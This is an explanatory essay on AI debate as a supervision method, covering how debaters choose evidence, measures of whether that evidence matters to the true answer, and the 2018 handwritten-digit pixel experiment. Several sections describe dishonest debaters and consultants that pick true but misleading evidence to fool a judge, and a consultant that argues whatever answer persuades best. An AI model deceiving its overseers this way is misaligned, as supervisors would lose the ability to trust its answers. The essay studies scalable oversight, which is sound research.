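# Whether the evidence that wins an AI debate is the evidence that matters to the true answer

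## How debate selects evidence, and two ways evidence can matter

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for rival answers to a question and a person, or a weaker model, decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* because the people who train a system may be unable to tell whether its answers are right, a problem they expected to grow as AI systems improve. Someone who could never find the flaw in an answer may still follow an argument about it once an opponent points it out. OpenAI's announcement for general readers, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

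### The game and its payoff

Both debaters receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge sees the question, both answers and the statements, then picks a winner. The payoff is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning. The original rules don't require the debaters to disagree, though experimenters usually assign one the true answer and the other a false one.

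Some questions come with more material than a judge can take in, such as an enormous photograph or a very long text. The debaters then see all of it and reveal small pieces to the judge as part of their statements. They may choose which pieces to show (a pixel, an image region, a feature, a sentence). Irving and colleagues require these pieces to be genuine, because debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin is never shown.

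The simplest example uses handwritten digits. The debaters see the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, sees only the pixels they uncover. Each debater names a digit, and then they take turns uncovering single pixels until four or six are visible. In one game that OpenAI describes, the image was a 5. Alice, arguing for a 6, uncovered pixels along the bottom curve. Bob replied with pixels in the top right corner, which most 6s lack, and the judge settled on 5. Hiding the image stands in for a difference in ability. Irving and colleagues write that the experiment replaces a debater who "thinks better" than the judge with one who "knows more".

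*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) applied the same arrangement to text. Human debaters argued over reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and a debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn. The interface highlighted verbatim quotations so that the judge could tell them from the debater's own claims.

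In all these versions, a debater's reward depends only on the verdict. A debater therefore gains by showing whichever component moves this particular judge towards its answer, given what the opponent is likely to show next. The truth affects the outcome only through the judge's skill at reading evidence and the opponent's interest in exposing a bad argument. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question. Even if the claim holds everywhere, it concerns only which answer wins, and leaves open whether the components that won are the ones on which the answer depends.

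### Consultancy, the one-sided comparison

To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one agent argues for one answer unopposed. Michael and colleagues assigned their consultant the correct answer half the time. They also doubled the consultant's allowance of text and quotation, so that a judge could receive as much per round from one consultant as from two debaters. They designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly.

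Consultancy removes both the case for the other answer and the chance to rebut. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates them with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer side by side but neither advocate sees the other's claims. Comparing double consultancy with debate shows how much refutation matters. One-sided consultancy remains the usual baseline. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a single GPT-4o consultant defended an assigned verdict on a factual claim and answered a human judge's questions over three rounds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also has a consultant argue for an assigned statement.

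Consultants in image experiments can sometimes choose which answer to argue for. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that has not been peer reviewed, the consultant picks whichever pair of answer and evidence the judge will score highest. It sees the whole image and could always name the true class, but it has no reason to do so unless the judge can tell the difference. Instead of looking for the best evidence for an assigned answer, it looks for the answer with the most persuasive evidence, whether or not that answer is true.

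### Why the record of a debate resembles an explanation

A finished debate leaves a record of two answers, a few components and a verdict. This record can look like an explanation of the answer, as if six pixels showed why an image is a 5. One reason is that the record is short. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story. The record's contents were also chosen by debaters who had seen everything, and an opponent with a strong incentive to object had the chance to do so. Irving and colleagues go further and argue that a single line of argument between strong debaters can serve as evidence for all the reasons behind an answer.

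*Illusory Causation in the Courtroom*, a review of psychological research, reports that people credit a stimulus with causal influence simply because it is more noticeable than the alternatives. For instance, viewers of videotaped confessions evaluated them differently depending on where the camera had pointed. This is a reason for caution about debate even before any experiment on it, because a reader of a debate's record can notice only the components that were revealed.

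The record of a debate may also lack the evidence that decided it. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue in ordinary language over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice misstates the colour of a pixel, Bob can win by revealing it. If he doesn't challenge her statement, the judge can treat his silence as a concession, so a pixel that nobody reveals can decide the game. Michael and colleagues saw a milder version of this with text. Their consultants quoted more new material per round (402 characters) than the two debaters did together (362). Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an opponent fails to refute it, even without a supporting quotation. If so, a debate's record can contain less of the underlying evidence than a consultancy's, even where the debate's verdict is more reliable.

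### Decisive evidence and causally important evidence

Decisive evidence consists of the revealed components that determine a given judge's verdict. If they were removed or replaced with others, that judge would decide differently. Decisive evidence is therefore a cause of the verdict in the ordinary sense. A component is causally important to a target if changing the component would change the target. A claim of causal importance has to name its target, because the same pixel can matter a great deal to one target and not at all to another.

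Three targets are easy to confuse: the judge's verdict, the output of a classifier that someone wants to explain, and the truth about the world. The classifier's output is the target when, for example, a hospital wants to know why its software flagged a scan. A good explanation then identifies what led the software to flag it, even if the software was wrong. *I Am Big, You Are Little* (2025) studies the smallest sets of pixels that suffice for an image classifier to reach its answer. The paper mostly avoids the word "explanation" because many of the sets are so small that their use to a human is doubtful, and it does not claim that a set contains everything relevant to the classifier.

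A data set from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) shows how much the targets can differ. The researchers labelled images of handwritten digits 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour matched the resulting label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another. In the test set they reversed the relation, so that colour matched the label in only 10% of images. A network trained in the standard way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, because it classified mainly by colour.

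Recolouring an image would often change that network's output but not the label, which the researchers had fixed before they chose a colour. A debate judge trained on the same images would presumably also rely on colour, and a debater could then win by showing it a single red pixel. On most of the training images, that debater would be arguing for the correct label.

### What it means for a pixel to matter to the truth

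The truth is the hardest of the three targets to handle, because for many images the true answer causes the pixels. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses handwriting as its example. A person intends to write a 7, the intention moves the hand, and the movement produces the image. A program that reads digits therefore works backwards from effect to cause. Erasing a stroke afterwards doesn't change what the writer meant. On this account, no pixel causes the true answer, so it would be pointless to ask whether the winning pixels did.

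Others dispute this account. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a conversation between two fictional students. One argues that image classification usually predicts an effect from its cause, because people produce the labels by looking at the pixels. The other replies that some labels have a different origin, as when an X-ray is labeled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes both positions and adds a third, in which hidden variables affect both the image and the label.

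Debate experiments do not need to resolve this dispute, as long as any claim that a component matters says in which sense. A component matters in the labelling-rule sense if changing it and applying the rule again, for example by asking the annotators to look again, would change the label. It matters in the information sense if learning its value should change how probable each label is. In the coloured digits, colour carries more information about the label than shape does, but the labelling rule ignores colour. What a component indicates about the label also depends on the population of images. A red pixel is as informative in the test set as in the better-matched training set, but it points to the opposite label.

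For text, the labelling-rule sense is usually more natural, because rewriting a crucial sentence of a story changes the correct answer to a question about it. But "the truth" can still depend on the question's writer. Michael and colleagues note that their judges earned points for choosing the answer the writer had marked as correct, so an ambiguous question turned into a debate about what the writer had in mind.

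### Right verdicts on unimportant evidence, and wrong verdicts on true evidence

Evidence can decide a trial even when it has little to do with the truth. Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes an experiment he and Loftus published in 1989. College students read a summary of a trial in which two eyewitnesses disagreed about whether the defendant was the culprit. In one version, the defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items"; in another, she recalled a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. When the prosecution witness admitted she could not remember the items, 47% of the students who read the vague version voted to convict, compared with 6% of those who read the detailed one.

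If the defendant was innocent, the detail about the Milk Duds led many jurors to a true verdict, even though his innocence did not depend on what the culprit dropped. The detail probably carried little information either. Jurors seem to have taken it as a sign that the witness had a good memory for faces, but Bell cites a 1981 study in which people who identified a culprit correctly had poorer memories for peripheral details. Having an opposing witness did not help, since the detail had a significant effect only when the other side tried to match it and failed. The effect was probably larger than usual, because Bell also reports studies in which trivial details made no significant difference.

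In this failure, the judge reaches the right verdict on unimportant evidence. *Jury Decision Making*, a review of research on jurors, similarly observes that jurors might reach good decisions despite poor comprehension. Debate experiments usually measure success by how often the judge is right, so they count every such verdict as a success. To detect the failure, someone has to change the evidence and check whether the target changes with it.

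Counting does reveal the opposite failure, in which the judge reaches a wrong verdict from evidence that is true but selected. A debater in the digit game cannot lie about a pixel but can choose pixels to mislead, and in the 2018 experiment the dishonest side won about one game in nine with six pixels. With text, dishonest consultants in the study by Michael and colleagues deceived their judges 40% of the time. The researchers tagged the reasons for each wrong verdict. In 52% of the wrong verdicts from consultancy, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of those from debate, the debater with the correct answer failed to present important evidence when it was needed. These percentages are coarse because the accuracy figures imply only about 25 wrong verdicts in each setting.

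Having an opponent helps when evidence is missing, because the honest debater gains by supplying whatever the dishonest one left out. It does much less to stop a judge from reaching the right verdict based on unimportant evidence. A debater who can win for the true answer with an incidental fact has no reason to look for a better one, and the opponent only gains from showing that the fact is incidental if this would change the judge's mind.

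## Measuring how much a component matters

A researcher who wants to know whether a debate's winning evidence matters to the true answer has to choose a measure, and some of the common ones describe the judge rather than the true answer. An invented debate over three features shows how much the measures can differ, and it is small enough to calculate all of them by hand.

### A debate over three features

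Each case has three features, x1, x2 and x3, each either +1 or −1. The true answer is x1, which is +1 half the time. x2 agrees with x1 in 90% of cases, and x3 is a coin flip. The judge multiplies each feature it sees by a fixed weight (1 for x1, 2.2 for x2 and 0 for x3), adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. One debater argues for the true answer and the other, the liar, argues for its opposite. Each debater reveals one feature, and its score is the judge's margin, the amount by which the total favours its answer.

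Suppose the true answer is +1 (the other case is symmetric). In 90% of cases x2 is also +1. The honest debater then shows x2, which adds 2.2 to the total, rather than x1, which would add only 1. Showing either of those features would hurt the liar, so it shows x3, which adds nothing. The total is 2.2 and the judge is right. In the other 10% of cases x2 is −1. The honest debater shows x1, the liar shows x2, and the total is 1 − 2.2 = −1.2, so the judge is wrong. The results are the same whichever debater moves first.

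The judge is therefore right 90% of the time. The feature x2 appears in every debate. The only feature that determines the answer is x1, and it appears only in the debates the judge gets wrong, so anyone who studied just the debates with correct verdicts would never see it.

The judge's error is giving x1 too little weight. If the total stands for log-odds, the scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up, x1's weight of 1 means a probability of only 73%, although x1 settles the matter. The weight of 2.2 for x2 means 90%, which is correct when x2 appears alone. Raising x1's weight to 5 reverses the result. The honest debater now shows x1 in every debate, and the judge is always right, because even when the liar replies with a contrary x2 the total is 5 − 2.2 = 2.8. Any weight for x1 above 2.2 has this effect, as does a judge that ignores x2 and x3.

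The honest debater's choice of evidence also depends on the payoff. Suppose the original judge's debaters care only about winning, not about the margin. When x1 and x2 agree, the honest debater wins with either x1 (a total of 1) or x2 (a total of 2.2), so it is indifferent between them. The judge is still right in 90% of cases, but the debaters' incentives no longer determine whether the record of a correct verdict contains x1. If the judge instead picks its answer at random according to its stated probabilities, the honest debater wins 90% of the time with x2 and 73% with x1, so it prefers x2 again.

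### Sufficiency and necessity for the judge

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines two widely used scores for language models that mark the passages behind their answers. Both apply equally well to a debate judge. Let J(all) be the probability the judge assigns to its answer when it sees every component, J(R) the probability when it sees only the set R, and J(all without R) the probability when it sees everything except R.

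sufficiency = J(all) − J(R)

comprehensiveness = J(all) − J(all without R)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means R alone supports the answer almost as well as the whole input does. A high comprehensiveness score means the judge needed R, so comprehensiveness measures necessity. A simpler definition of a sufficient set only requires J(R) to reach a stated threshold, without a comparison to the whole input.

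In one case from the three-feature debate, x1 and x2 agree. The judge would be 96% confident if it saw everything, 90% confident with x2 alone and 73% confident with x1 alone. The sufficiency score is therefore 0.06 for x2 and 0.23 for x1. Removing x2 lowers the judge's confidence by 0.23, and removing x1 lowers it by 0.06. Both scores rank x2 first, which is correct as a description of this judge. But both come from intervening on the judge, by changing its input and observing its response, so they cannot show what the true answer depends on.

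A set of evidence can be sufficient without being necessary, such as when a text gives the same fact twice. DeYoung and colleagues found that human annotators had generally marked enough text to justify an answer, but not always all the text that supported it, so the researchers collected fuller annotations for some of the data.

A reader also can't tell by looking at evidence whether it influenced a model. DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of ranking the words in film reviews. One used attention weights, the numbers inside the network that govern how much each word contributes. The other used LIME, a method that perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the responses. The attention weights agreed better with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a scale from 0 to 1). But deleting the words LIME ranked highest reduced the model's confidence by an average of 0.187,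 compared with 0.129 for the words ranked highest by attention.

### Precision and mutual information with the true answer

Other measures do not involve the judge. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses two of them to derive guarantees about the evidence that a selector sends to a classifier. The precision of a component is the probability that another case containing the component has the same label as this one. In the three-feature debate, precision is 1 for x1, 0.9 for x2 and 0.5 for x3.

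Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about the label disappears when the component is present:

I = H(label) − H(label, given the component)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit when two labels are equally likely and zero when the label is certain. x1 provides one bit of information about the label, x2 provides 0.53 bits and x3 provides none. If a selector's average precision is p, the average mutual information is at least H(label) − Hb(p), where Hb(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). At a precision of 0.9, Hb is 0.47 bits, so the lower bound for x2 is 0.53 bits, which equals its actual value.

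Neither measure involves an intervention, so a feature that merely accompanies the answer can score highly, as colour would in the coloured digits. Individually, x2 scores 0.53 bits, even though someone who already knows x1 learns nothing from it.

Precision also has to be measured over the whole population, not just over the evidence that a selector chose to show. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate why with images of boats and islands, in which sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, so each feature has a precision of 0.5. If a selector shows the sea whenever the image contains a boat and the sky whenever it contains an island, a classifier that has learned this code will always be right. Its accuracy would wrongly suggest that the sea is excellent evidence of a boat.

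### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Components join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the payoff v when it joins. Since that change depends on who joined earlier, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) writes it as a sum over all M! orders of M components, where B is the set that joined before component i:

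φ(i) = (1/M!) × Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

If v is the judge's total, the order makes no difference, and in an agreeing case x1, x2 and x3 receive 1, 2.2 and 0. If v is the true answer, the answer must also be defined for cases where only some features are known. The conditional version takes the average answer among cases that share the known values. The interventional version sets the known features and draws the others from the population regardless of the known values.

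The two versions give x2 different credit. Before anything is known, the expected answer is 0. Observing that x2 is +1 raises it to 0.8, so in the conditional version x2 gets 0.8 if it is added before x1 and 0 if it is added after. Its average credit is 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for x1. In the interventional version, x2 is set to +1 by hand, which reveals nothing about x1, so x1 gets the full credit of 1 and x2 gets 0.

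Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a more extreme example, in which x2 always equals x1 and a program's output depends only on x1. The conditional version gives both features equal credit, and Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is right. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) also calls the conditional result misleading in a case where x2 equals x1 only some of the time. Janzing and colleagues also distinguish the values fed into a program from the real features of the object. The inputs cause the program's output, so it makes sense to ask how a classifier's output would change if a pixel changed, whether or not pixels cause the true answer.

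Not everyone accepts that conclusion. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the view of Adler and colleagues, who treat a feature's influence as the information it carries and so consider credit for x2 appropriate. The paper also finds drawbacks in both versions, since the conditional version needs a model of how the features relate to each other, and the interventional version runs the program on combinations of features that may never occur. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions agree only when features are independent, and recommends that every paper state which one it uses.

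The table gives the results for an agreeing case, with the frequency of each feature over all debates in the last row.

| Measure | Target | Intervention? | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | Judge | Yes | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Comprehensiveness | Judge | Yes | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the judge's total | Judge | Yes | 1 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Precision | True answer | No | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
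| Mutual information (bits) | True answer | No | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | True answer | No | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Interventional Shapley value | True answer | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of debates in which it appears | – | – | 10% | 100% | 90% |

Every measure that targets the judge ranks x2 first, while every measure that targets the true answer ranks x1 first. A researcher could also apply the same measures to another target, for instance by calculating a component's precision for a classifier's output instead of the true label.

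### Deleting the evidence and running the target again

The most direct practical test is to delete the revealed components and see what changes. In an agreeing case, deleting x2 from the record leaves the judge with only x3 and a total of zero, so x2 was decisive for the judge. But changing x2 and reapplying the rule for the true answer gives the same answer, so x2 was not causally important to the truth.

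A researcher can also rerun the whole debate with x2 unavailable to both sides. The honest debater then shows x1 every time, and the liar has only x3 left to show. The judge's accuracy rises from 90% to 100%, even though x2 decided every debate when it was available. Someone who deletes evidence only from finished records would miss this increase, because the records don't include what the debaters would have done instead.

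A related dispute concerns text models in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor sees only those words. DeYoung and colleagues treat the selected words as inherently faithful, since the predictor had nothing else to go on, just as a debate judge has only the revealed components. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) objects that the selector may already have made the decision for reasons it does not pass on. In the paper's example, a film review praises a movie about the history of Iran but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then shows the predictor only "disappointed". Deleting "disappointed" would change the predictor's answer, so the word appears to matter when only the predictor is tested. But replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change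 the answer of the whole system.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose that the predictor should first decide using the full text, and the selector must then find words that lead the predictor to the same answer. This guarantees that the words are sufficient evidence for the decision, but not that they are necessary. The method cannot be used in a debate whose judge cannot take in the full material.

### Masked inputs and retraining

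Deleting part of an image can lower a classifier's confidence even if that part was unimportant. The researcher must replace the deleted part with something else, such as black pixels or a blur, and a classifier trained on whole photographs has rarely seen images altered this way. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) credits this objection to Hooker and colleagues, who proposed a remedy in 2019 called remove and retrain (ROAR). ROAR deletes from every image the features that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. Many popular explanation methods did no better than random deletion.

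Cai and colleagues reproduced this result by deleting 90% of the features, using three explanation methods on three sets of small images. They argue that the test was at fault, partly because features can be redundant. In the three-feature debate, a judge retrained without x1 would still be right 90% of the time by relying on x2, so deleting x1 would seem to do little damage even though x1 fixes the answer. Parts of an object can also suggest a rival class. Explanation methods give these parts negative scores, so they remain when the highest-scoring features are deleted, and the new model learns to use them.

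Cai and colleagues instead keep the highest-ranked features, delete the rest and then retrain. This tests whether the explanation found features that influence the decision, without requiring it to find everything relevant to the task. A method called integrated gradients, which compares the image with a baseline such as a blank one, came first on all three data sets. Cai and colleagues count this in the test's favour because theory had predicted the ranking. That is fairly weak support, because a test that confirms the expected winner may still be wrong about the other methods. On a larger model, a Swin transformer, integrated gradients did barely better than random, which they attribute to a weakness of the method rather than the test.

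Retraining also produces a different model from the one whose output needed explaining, and the new model may use evidence that the original ignored. Cai and colleagues limit this problem by retraining only the final layer of the original network, which is also about 100 times faster than retraining all of it. In the three-feature debate, a judge retrained on one feature would be right 100% of the time with x1, 90% with x2 and 50% with x3. These are the precision values, so full retraining measures what the evidence indicates about the label rather than how the original judge used it.

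The problem of masked inputs arises in every debate game, because the judge never sees a whole image. Experimenters usually train the judge on randomly chosen components, but debaters don't choose them at random. Training the judge on the debaters' choices reduces this mismatch, but it also changes the judge, which gives the debaters reason to choose different evidence.

### Replacing the judge, and shuffling who revealed what

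Another test is to give the same record to a different judge. If the verdict changes, the evidence probably worked because of some peculiarity of the first judge. An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret, because the two judges may share a shortcut. The corrected judge, with a weight of 5 for x1, would still answer correctly from a record containing only x2 and x3. Letting the debaters choose evidence again for the new judge is more informative, since the honest debater would then switch to x1. Experiments on selecting sentences for readers have used replacement judges.

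The shuffling test keeps the revealed components but swaps the names of the debaters who revealed them. The judge in the three-feature debate would give the same verdict, because it only adds up weights. A judge that considers motives might change its verdict, which would show that the verdict depended partly on who presented the evidence.

Such a judge may not be making a mistake, since the debaters' choices can be informative. In the three-feature debate with the original judge, a record of x2 and x3 occurs only when x1 and x2 agree. An observer who knew how the debaters play could follow x1 whenever it appeared, follow x2 whenever it appeared with x3, and be right every time. x2 alone has a precision of only 0.9, so the rest of the information comes from which features the debaters choose, as in the example of the boats and islands.

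Jacovi and Goldberg looked for a similar signal in three existing text systems. They trained a separate classifier to predict each system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On news articles with four possible topics, the classifier was right between 35% and 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They stress that this shows only that nothing prevented the systems from using the positions, not that they did. The equivalent check in a debate would show a judge which components each side revealed but hide their contents.

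### Why faithfulness criteria disagree, and how to choose one

Even when everyone agrees that the target is a particular model, different criteria can favour different explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, demonstrate this by adding a third criterion to sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Infidelity applies to explanations that give every feature a number, and it checks how well those numbers predict changes in the model's score:

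infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

In their example, a model with four features scores 20 when all four are switched on. Switching off one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Three explanations rank the features differently, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness consider only the top two features in each ranking.

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
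|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each criterion leads to a different choice, which is possible because the features work in combination. When every feature is on, switching off feature 1 lowers the score the most, but features 1 and 2 on their own give a score of only 1.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and find that the criteria differ in which altered inputs they compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour and how they combine the results. They argue that the criteria disagree because an explanation often leaves its claim unstated. For example, a highlighted set of words could mean either that the prediction depends on those words or that the words are enough to support it. Measurement error doesn't account for the disagreement, because each criterion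 calculates its own quantity exactly.

Any justification for a choice must therefore come from the setting. Shanklin and colleagues name three sources: the form of the explanation and what it explains, the rules that govern what it must disclose, and the purpose it serves. They apply these to the notices stating the "principal reasons" for a refusal, which American lenders must send when they deny credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, measured against the profile of an approved applicant. The setting helps to select that profile, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused instead of approving, and should show applicants where they fell short. A profile close to the approval threshold is therefore easier to defend than an excellent one.

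The setting leaves open how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. Measuring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone fails in a different case. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors are assigned zero.

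Shanklin and colleagues limit their argument to explanations of prediction models, but the record of a debate is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the revealed components were enough to persuade this judge against this opponent, or that the true answer depends on them. Only a test that uses the true answer as its target can support the second claim.

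## The 2018 pixel debate on handwritten digits

In the first experiment on AI debate, Irving and colleagues played the digit game on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and recorded which debater won. They did not test whether the winning evidence mattered to the true answer. Their results show how much a judge can gain when two opponents choose its evidence. The judge's remaining mistakes point to a kind of evidence that the rules did not allow the debaters to show.

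### How the game worked

An MNIST image is 28 by 28 pixels, with a white or grey digit on a black background. Black pixels have the value zero. The judge was a small convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, with a design from a public tutorial for the software library TensorFlow. Irving and colleagues changed only the input, replacing the whole image with two grids. One marked which pixels were visible, and the other gave their brightness, with zeros everywhere else.

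Irving and colleagues trained one judge to name the digit from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels and another to name it from four. On random pixels, the six-pixel judge was right 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, compared with about 10% for guessing. They then froze both judges, meaning they trained them no further. They thought that training the judge together with the debaters would be a particularly bad test of debate, because it would require the true answers during the games, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody has.

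An honest player and a liar then played the game described above, but could reveal only nonzero pixels. After the last pixel was revealed, the judge converted the visible pixels into ten scores, called logits, one for each digit. The player whose digit scored higher won, and the other eight scores didn't count.

Irving and colleagues fixed the roles in advance to check for each image whether honesty is the better strategy. If the honest player beats every possible lie about an image, a player who only wants to win should tell the truth about it.

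The players were search programs, not trained networks. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing software that tries out many continuations of a game and concentrates on the moves that turn out well. Before each move, a player ran 10,000 of these trials, known as rollouts, and used the actual judge to score the final position of each one. To stop the search from neglecting any pixel, every pixel received a bonus:

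bonus = (1 / number of nonzero pixels) × √(rollouts so far from this position) / (1 + rollouts through this pixel)

The bonus shrinks as the search tries a pixel more often. Irving and colleagues took the rule from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose search adds the bonus to a move's average result so far. After the search, the player revealed the pixel with the most rollouts.

The players searched on the test images with full access to the judge, so they did not have to generalise from one image to another. Only the judge had to handle images it had not seen in training. Irving and colleagues therefore describe the set-up as a limiting case in which the debaters make no generalisation errors. The debaters still did not play perfectly, because 10,000 rollouts cannot cover every possible game. If a digit has 150 nonzero pixels, two players can reveal six of them in about ten trillion different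 sequences.

### Who won, and the advantage of moving second

The experiment had two versions. With precommitment, the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed. Without it, the judge chose whichever of the ten digits scored highest, and the liar won if that digit was wrong. The table gives the share of games that the honest player won.

| Visible pixels | First to move | Without precommitment | With precommitment |
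|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player always did better when the liar moved first. Without precommitment, the honest player gained 17.4 percentage points by moving second with four pixels and 14.1 with six. With precommitment, the gain was about three points in both cases.

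Irving and colleagues explain the advantage of moving second by arguing that the second player can copy the first player's strategy. Suppose the first player has a strategy that always wins. The second player can use the same strategy by ignoring, on each turn, the pixel that has just appeared and responding only to the earlier ones. The judge sees the final set of pixels but not their order, so the result is a position that the winning strategy could have reached by moving first. Moving second is therefore no worse than moving first, at least for perfect players, though the argument needs a small repair if both players want the same pixel.

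The limits of the search probably added to the advantage. In the example with 150 nonzero pixels, the player making the sixth move has only 145 pixels left and can try each one on the judge. The player making the fifth move faces 146 × 145 = 21,170 possible endings, about twice as many as it can examine with its rollouts.

The gap of 14 to 17 points between moving first and moving second suggests that, without precommitment, many verdicts could still have gone either way near the end. Irving and colleagues write that a debate isn't working if each new statement still swings the judge at the end, and they suggest asking for the judge's opinion along the way to check. When verdicts are this unsettled, the last pixel may be decisive simply because no reply can follow it.

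### Why precommitment matters

Without precommitment, a liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so it can switch digits in response to what the honest player reveals. A liar that has committed to one digit needs the judge to pick that digit, whatever the honest player reveals.

An invented endgame shows the difference. The true digit is a 5, and the honest player has one pixel left to reveal. It can choose pixel A or pixel B, which lead to these scores:

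| Last pixel | Score for 5 | Score for 3 | Score for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the liar hasn't committed to a digit, it wins whether the honest player reveals A or B, because 3 has the highest score after A and 8 has the highest after B. If the liar has committed to 3, the honest player reveals B and wins 2 to 1. If it has committed to 8, the honest player reveals A and wins by the same score.

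Irving and colleagues connect precommitment to their general case for short debates. A claim made in advance reduces the number of arguments the debate has to cover, so a few statements can be enough. Precommitment also reduces the advantage of moving second, because a liar with the last move has to promote the digit already claimed instead of picking whichever wrong digit is closest to winning.

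The liar could still choose its lie carefully. Irving and colleagues played nine games on every image, one for each false digit, and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if any of the nine lies succeeded. The search is partly random, so the best of nine results would sometimes be due to luck. They reduced this effect by averaging three games for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest player's win rate was 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

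### How much of the gain came from choosing the pixels

OpenAI's announcement describes the main result as a debate that turns a 59.4% accurate classifier into an 88.9% accurate one, but the two figures measure accuracy on different tasks. The judge had to pick the right digit out of ten when it saw random pixels, but only out of two in a debate with precommitment. However, the liar in the debate chose a wrong digit that was more likely to fool the judge.

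Games without precommitment allow a fairer comparison with random pixels, because the judge picks from all ten digits in both cases. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 59.7% with four. When the honest player moved first in the four-pixel game, accuracy was only 51.0%, less than three points higher than with random pixels.

Irving and colleagues don't report how often random pixels would favour the true digit over a rival named in advance, which is the baseline for judging the precommitted games. With six pixels, this figure must be at least 59.4%, because a digit with the highest of ten scores also beats any single rival. It may well be much higher, in which case some of the 88.9% would come from having to choose between only two digits instead of ten, and not from the debaters' skill in selecting evidence.

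Even the smaller gain is meaningful, because the judge did better with pixels chosen in debate than with random pixels, although half of the debate pixels came from a player trying to make it fail. The experiment therefore supports the claim that selection by opponents can help a fixed judge more than random selection does. Debate may not be the only way to help the judge this much, since *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* found that averaging a frozen judge's answers over many random selections did almost as well.

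The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls the experiments promising but asks for evidence on two further questions. One is whether lying remains harder than refuting a lie when statements are not as easy to check as pixels. The other is whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception.

### What the winning pixels were chosen to do

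The players chose pixels for their effect on one network's scores, and they could test that effect before revealing anything. Some pixels help the honest player because they lie on a stroke that is missing from the digit the other player claims. The top right corner that separated the 5 from the 6 in OpenAI's example probably helped for this reason.

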